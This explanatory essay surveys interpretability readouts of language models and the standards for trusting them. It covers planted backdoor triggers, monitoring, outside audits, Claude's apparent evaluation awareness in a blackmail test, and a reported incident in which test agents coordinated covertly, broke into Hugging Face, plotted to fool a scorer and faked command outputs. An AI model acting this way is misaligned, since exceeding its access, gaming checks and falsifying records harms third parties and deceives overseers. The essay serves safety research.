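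Translation preserves a text's position relative to other texts. A translated vector is still a list of numbers, and a person learns no more from reading it than from reading the original. But it lets someone use tools built for the second model, such as a classifier that labels passages by topic. Someone who obtained a private database of vectors might learn about the documents behind them without access to the model that produced them. The vectors represent finished passages, so successful translation doesn't show that the method would work on activations from the middle of a language model's reasoning.

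Other researchers have connected the activations of different models by training on questions with known answers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes an adapter that lets one language model answer questions about activations from Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen models without seeing the source text. This approach was competitive with strong methods in which models explain their own activations, and the adapter was essential for recovering details of the input. The result fits earlier evidence that a model's advantage in explaining its own activations comes largely from already sharing an activation space with the target.

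### Do models converge?

Translation would be easier if all capable models represented the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a common statistical picture of the world as they improve, even if some train on text and others on images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. As evidence, they reported that similarity scores between models rose as the models became more capable.

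Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that these scores also rise just because networks are larger. They shuffled the data so that the two models' vectors for the same item no longer lined up, which meant that any remaining similarity could not come from shared meaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two small models score 0.30 and two large ones score 0.50, but after shuffling they still score 0.10 and 0.30. Subtracting the shuffled scores leaves a true agreement of 0.20 for both pairs, so the apparent convergence in this example is only an effect of size.

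After this correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were close neighbors, even between text and images, but not in the distances between those items. For example, two models might both place "cello" nearest to "violin", but one might place them much closer together than the other does. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the more modest hypothesis that models converge on shared local neighborhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures of overall and local similarity differ in more than scale, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

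These findings make it risky to assume that all models are becoming alike and that a translator will therefore work for any two of them. Particular translations may still be valid, and researchers can check them by comparing a translated vector with the one the second model actually produces.

Agreement between models also wouldn't make their concepts more human. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift toward alien representations. Deeper layers could also store the same concepts in a form the test can't detect, as happened with the first linear probes on Othello-GPT.

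### Usable without being describable

In each of these cases, a recipient could do something with a state that nobody had described well. The grandmasters solved more puzzles, Gemini gave shorter answers to a request for "lack", and a translated vector can work with another model's tools. So a state can be teachable, usable or transferable without being describable. Each property needs its own test, and passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others.

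The same gap can exist when the export is in English. Denamganaï cites a test of Slava Chalnev's version of an NLA, in which the NLA's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better than the explanations at classifying the same activations, so the text had lost, or failed to make clear, information that a simple classifier could read from the numbers.

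An export without words has a serious drawback for someone checking a model's safety, because it doesn't give them a claim about the model's goals to test, as even a false sentence would. A grandmaster who plays better after studying AlphaZero's puzzles has learned something real, but can't use it to tell anyone what AlphaZero is trying to do.

### Triggers that readouts can miss

Verbal tools can find things that a model refuses to say or is unable to say. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs, trained only on the original models, to models trained to play Taboo. When three versions of one model processed identical text, the NLA produced a different answer from each version's activations, so it could not have been inferring the word from the text.

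Planted triggers are harder to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the model learns to agree with the user instead. If the trigger works, the model agrees almost every time the phrase appears, but its answers to ordinary questions show no sign of the trigger.

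A model has to represent a secret word while playing because the word affects its hints, but a trigger doesn't have to influence anything until it appears. If the input doesn't contain "Quartz ledger:", the activations may hold no trace of the phrase, in which case no readout of them, verbal or otherwise, could reveal it. The information is stored in the model's weights, as stated in the paper's title.

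Even when the trigger is present, its signal may not resemble the behavior it causes. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was at right angles to the model's usual direction for French, so a monitor looking for French there would find nothing unusual.

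The modified three-number network, in which the logit lens missed "French", shows how this can happen. Its early activation, (0, 0, 2), is at right angles to the French direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), but a later layer converts it into a lead for "chien". The Jacobian lens detected this because the later layer always made that conversion. If the conversion happens only when the Latin phrase is present, an average over ordinary prompts could miss it.

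Some triggers are less separate from normal processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that triggers for switching languages shared attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention mechanism, with ordinary language processing. For the most important shared head, the outputs for a trigger and for natural text in the same language had cosine similarities from 0.13 to 0.80, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A tool that recognizes natural text in a given language might therefore detect some triggers and miss others, depending on the language, the model and the layer it reads.

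## Standards for a readout that others can rely on

An auditor or regulator will usually receive a readout without having trained the tool or studied the model. If all they get is an English sentence, they can't tell which layer it came from, whether anyone tested it or how often the tool is wrong. Researchers have proposed several standards for what should accompany a readout. All of them require someone to change the internal state and observe what the model does. They differ on what else counts as evidence and on when a claim is good enough to act on.

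### Three conditions for trusting an explanation

Šekrst and Geld, who argued that a successful reconstruction doesn't make an explanation faithful, propose three conditions, which they call independence, reference and stakes.

A check is independent if it can refute the explanation and the tool's training could not have adapted to it. Changing the model's internal state and observing its behavior meets both conditions, but reconstruction does not, because the verbalizer was trained to succeed at it. An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of nine out of ten such interventions deserves more trust than one that predicts six.

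Testing every sentence this way would be slow, so Šekrst and Geld suggest testing a sample by editing claims and steering the model, as in the rhyme experiment. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstructed activation, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If the edit does change the activation, the researcher can test the claim with little effort by steering the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions, although the model may just be responding to the edited word.

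Reference is what a sentence is about, as opposed to what caused it. Suppose a state is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It could stand for Texas, large cities in the southern United States, or just those three places. The verbalizer's sentence also has several possible causes, including its prompt and the summaries it first learned from. Šekrst and Geld therefore want identifying and characterizing claims in separate fields, so that a reader can see which the reconstruction score supports. For example, "this state is stronger in tests than in real use" would go in one field and "the state is a belief about being tested" in the other.

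Under the stakes condition, the proof required depends on the use. For deciding where to look next, an error rate and separate fields may be enough. In an audit, a characterizing claim should pass an intervention test before it goes on the record. Šekrst and Geld would also treat the tool's error rate on claims that people can check as a minimum for claims they can't. For the released Llama 3.3 70B NLA, 76% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text, so a reader would start by assuming that any claim about the model's reasoning has at least a 76% chance of being wrong. This is a sensible precaution, but the true error rate could be lower, since claims that are harder to check aren't necessarily wrong more often.

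### Five ways to score a method

Barez and colleagues propose a broader framework, which scores interpretability methods on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it asks | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's estimates of importance match real effects? | Correlation between estimated effects and those of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behavior does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which changing the identified parts has a meaningful effect |
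| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between training runs, or between rewordings of a prompt |
| Causal validity | Are the identified parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior? | Performance lost when researchers remove those parts |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

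The framework is partly a response to cherry-picking. Researchers often publish the examples on which a method worked and leave out failures and comparisons with simpler methods. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to define the behavior and the criteria for success at the start, include baselines such as random directions, and report all five kinds of score, even the unfavorable ones. They acknowledge that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies and that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary.

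Barez and colleagues add four checks for a model's self-reports. If a model reports that a feature drove its answer, removing the feature should change the answer. Other tools, such as probes, should find the information that the model reports using. The report should stay the same when someone rewords the question or asks it again. And the model's stated confidence should match how often its explanations are right. Even when self-reports pass these checks, they consider them insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden goal, or for any setting in which the model has a strong incentive to mislead.

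### Five stages for testing a feature

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) arranges similar ideas into a sequence. Researchers write down their hypotheses, extract candidate features, test them by intervention, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and measure how well the features work as part of a larger monitoring system. A feature remains a candidate until intervening on it changes the model's behavior in the predicted direction.

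Munigety demonstrated the method on GPT-2 small, a public model with 124 million parameters, using prompts like "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. For each of 16 names, a sparse autoencoder trained on the last token's activations had at least one feature that was much more active when that name was the answer than when it was the repeated name.

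Removing the 15 most selective of these features affected GPT-2's choice of name less than their activity alone would suggest. Munigety found that the model was still right on 98% of prompts, and that the right name's average lead in score over the wrong one fell only from 3.71 to 3.33. The ten most selective features each favored a different name, so the test may have removed very few that mattered for any given answer. The test shows that these features contribute to the answer, but GPT-2 could still depend on a larger group of them.

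Barez and colleagues measure a part's necessity as the share of performance lost when researchers remove it. For these figures, the result depends heavily on the metric used for performance. The 15 features have a necessity of 10% if performance means the gap between the two scores (1 − 3.33/3.71), but less than 2% if it means the share of correct answers.

Munigety then reworded the prompts, for example to "After Mary and Tom arrived at the park, it was Tom who handed a book to". The features still activated for the right names, but removing one lowered the score gap by an average of 0.42 instead of 0.89. So an accurate label for a feature doesn't guarantee that a claim about its effect will stay accurate when the prompts are reworded.

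### Where the standards conflict

All three proposals treat an untested readout as a hypothesis, but they disagree about the purpose of an intervention test. Barez and colleagues make causal validity one of five dimensions and don't say which low scores should disqualify a readout. Šekrst and Geld would keep an untested characterizing claim out of an audit however well it did on other criteria. Their rule is more useful to anyone relying on a single sentence of a readout, because a method can score well on average and still be wrong about that sentence.

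Barez and colleagues count it in a method's favor if an explanation helps people predict what a model will do, but Šekrst and Geld see fluent text as a risk because readers may mistake fluency for accuracy. Testing how well people predict the model is better than asking whether they find an explanation convincing, but Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting tool would pass the prediction test without being faithful.

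Consistency is also a weak standard, because a tool can make the same mistake every time. Barez and colleagues partly avoid this by also comparing the effects of interventions across rewordings, which would have caught the drop from 0.89 to 0.42. Agreement between tools has a similar weakness, because a probe and an NLA could both be responding to how artificial a prompt looks.

On stakes, Munigety is more specific than the others and puts a price on each kind of error. If p is the share of cases in which the model makes a mistake, the expected cost per case is

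p × (share of mistakes missed) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm).

In an invented customer-service example, 2% of a model's draft replies confuse two people's names, a mistake that reaches a customer costs $50, and having an employee check a correct draft costs $0.42. With no monitor, mistakes cost $1,000 per 1,000 drafts. A monitor that caught every mistake but falsely flagged 4% of correct drafts would cost about $16. If each false alarm cost $50 instead of $0.42, the same monitor would cost $1,960, nearly twice as much as having none. The proof a readout needs therefore depends on what people do with it. For an alarm that only sends a draft to a person, Munigety accepts accurate detection without proof that the feature causes anything.

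Munigety estimates that the best monitor would cut the cost to $8.96. This estimate depends on invented prices and on the assumption that the monitor would catch the mistakes it is supposed to prevent. The monitor tests don't establish this, because they compared prompts in which a name was the right answer with prompts that didn't contain the name. A monitor could detect that "Mary" is the right answer without detecting that the model is about to give a wrong one.

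### A sample record

These proposals suggest what a record for a single readout should contain. Munigety's feature for "Mary" is a convenient example because the paper reports enough to fill in every field.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-2 small, public weights |
| Layer | 9, residual stream |
| Token | Last token of the prompt |
| Tool | Sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features, trained on 2,000 prompts of this type |
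| Raw output | Feature 622 is active |
| Identifying claim | Mary is the person receiving something |
| Characterizing claim | The feature helps to make "Mary" the model's answer |
| Intervention run | Remove feature 622 on prompts where "Mary" is the right answer |
| Result | The score gap in favor of "Mary" falls by 0.92, or by 0.74 on reworded prompts |
| Known error rate | Average for five such features: no misses, with false alarms on 1% of familiar prompts and 4% of reworded ones |

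The error rate applies only to the identifying claim. The intervention supports the characterizing claim, but it justifies only the wording "helps to make", not "decides", since the model usually has a score gap of more than 3. The record should also list untested conditions and those the tool can't handle. For example, the method doesn't work well for names like "Bartholomew", which GPT-2 splits into several tokens.

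The same form would have gaps if it were filled in for the explanation in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to regard the blackmail test as "a constructed scenario". The model, tool and raw output are known. The identifying claim might be that Claude represents the situation as artificial, and the characterizing claim might be that it declined to blackmail the engineer because it believed it was being tested. But no published experiment edited that explanation and checked whether Claude then acted differently, and nobody knows how often the NLA is wrong about beliefs. Under Šekrst and Geld's rules, the characterizing claim would stay in the record as a hypothesis.

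### Who can run the checks

Anyone can download GPT-2 and repeat Munigety's experiments, which took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. Open releases also let critics find faults that the developers missed or didn't measure. Outside researchers tested an NLA that Anthropic had released for an open model and found that its reconstructor depends little on specific claims. They can't repeat that test on Claude Opus 4.6 without Anthropic's help, and results from a smaller open model may not carry over.

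For closed models, outsiders depend on what the company lets them see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under several arrangements. In March 2026, it published a review of the report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had given METR an unredacted version of the report and other material for the review.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more limited, drawing only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report far from adequate for confidently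 ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reviewers can find weaknesses in an argument by reading it, and they clearly learned more from the internal version than they would have from the public one. But they can't test a readout just by reading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. To check this, a reviewer would have to run tools on new transcripts and intervene on the model.

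Reviewers with deeper access may be unable to publish the evidence they rely on. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic shared extensive private information. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of the same project, drew on a private version of the risk report. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

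The same problem could arise with a readout, though neither document is about readouts. An evaluator might confirm an intervention but be unable to publish the layer, the raw output or the result, so the public would have to take the evaluator's word for it. METR dealt with this by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. An evaluator could do the same in a readout's record by marking a field as withheld instead of leaving it out.

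Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The October reviewers did not have this access because METR had started that review under earlier terms. How much this access helps with readouts will depend on whether evaluators can run the tools and interventions themselves.

### Investigating agents without the model

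In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent research organizations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They and OpenAI published separate reports on the same day in August (Fortune, 2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were working on a hacking benchmark, and many had tasks they could not complete as intended. Much of their discussion was about how to fool the automated scorer.

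The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought. They could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model behind the other 5% or so. OpenAI's technical report also attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype. The two accounts are not entirely independent, because OpenAI supplied the investigators' data and the investigators' remit did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report.

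The messages and transcripts were enough to reconstruct most of what the agents did, but they are weaker evidence of why they did it. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. This is a characterizing claim, and much of the support for it comes from what the agents wrote. Many agents had already found a way to generate the answers the benchmark required, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. If the investigators had been able to run the prototype, they could have told it that no one was checking the transcripts and seen whether it still joined the attack.

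Even the record of the agents' actions had been altered in places. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, showed signs that agents had faked the results of commands. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had lied, and it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Šekrst and Geld's independence condition is about how a tool is trained, but the same concern applies here, because the analyst may share the faults of the system it is investigating.

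Saved activations might have shown more about what the agents represented at particular moments. But the investigators would have needed tools trained for that prototype to read them, and the prototype itself to test the readings. After a future incident, keeping a secured copy of the model that approved investigators can run would make it possible to read the activations and test the readings.

### Readers who take a readout for testimony

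Most people who hear about a readout will see only a headline or a single sentence. Šekrst and Geld point out that Anthropic's announcement described NLAs as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and that some news outlets then reported that the tool revealed models' actual thoughts. The technical paper is worded much more carefully, but few nontechnical readers will read it.

If someone says that cilantro tastes like soap to them, we believe it because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. A verbalizer has no comparable track record, and its fluency comes from its training and isn't evidence that it is right. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat an NLA's explanation as testimony from the model, or treat the lack of a worrying explanation as proof of innocence. They compare an explanation to a witness's description that lets the police pick a suspect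 out of a lineup but doesn't include what the suspect did.

Separate fields and a label such as "hypothesis" should help if readers pay attention to them. Researchers could check whether they do by extending the test of human interpretability that Barez and colleagues propose. Some participants would predict a model's behavior without an explanation, some with a tested one, and some with a false one written in the same style. If the false explanation made people as confident as the tested one, the labels would not be protecting them.

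Readouts can also lose their value after people start relying on them. Training a model against a readout can teach the model to change what the readout shows without changing the behavior the readout was supposed to reveal.

### Outside review is not yet a standard of proof

Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge concerns who examines a company's models, and it doesn't establish that any law or company framework yet requires evidence from readouts, or requires a developer to test a readout by intervention and publish its error rate. Unless a developer names a specific rule that its readout had to meet, an auditor should treat the readout as voluntary evidence and ask for the missing fields.
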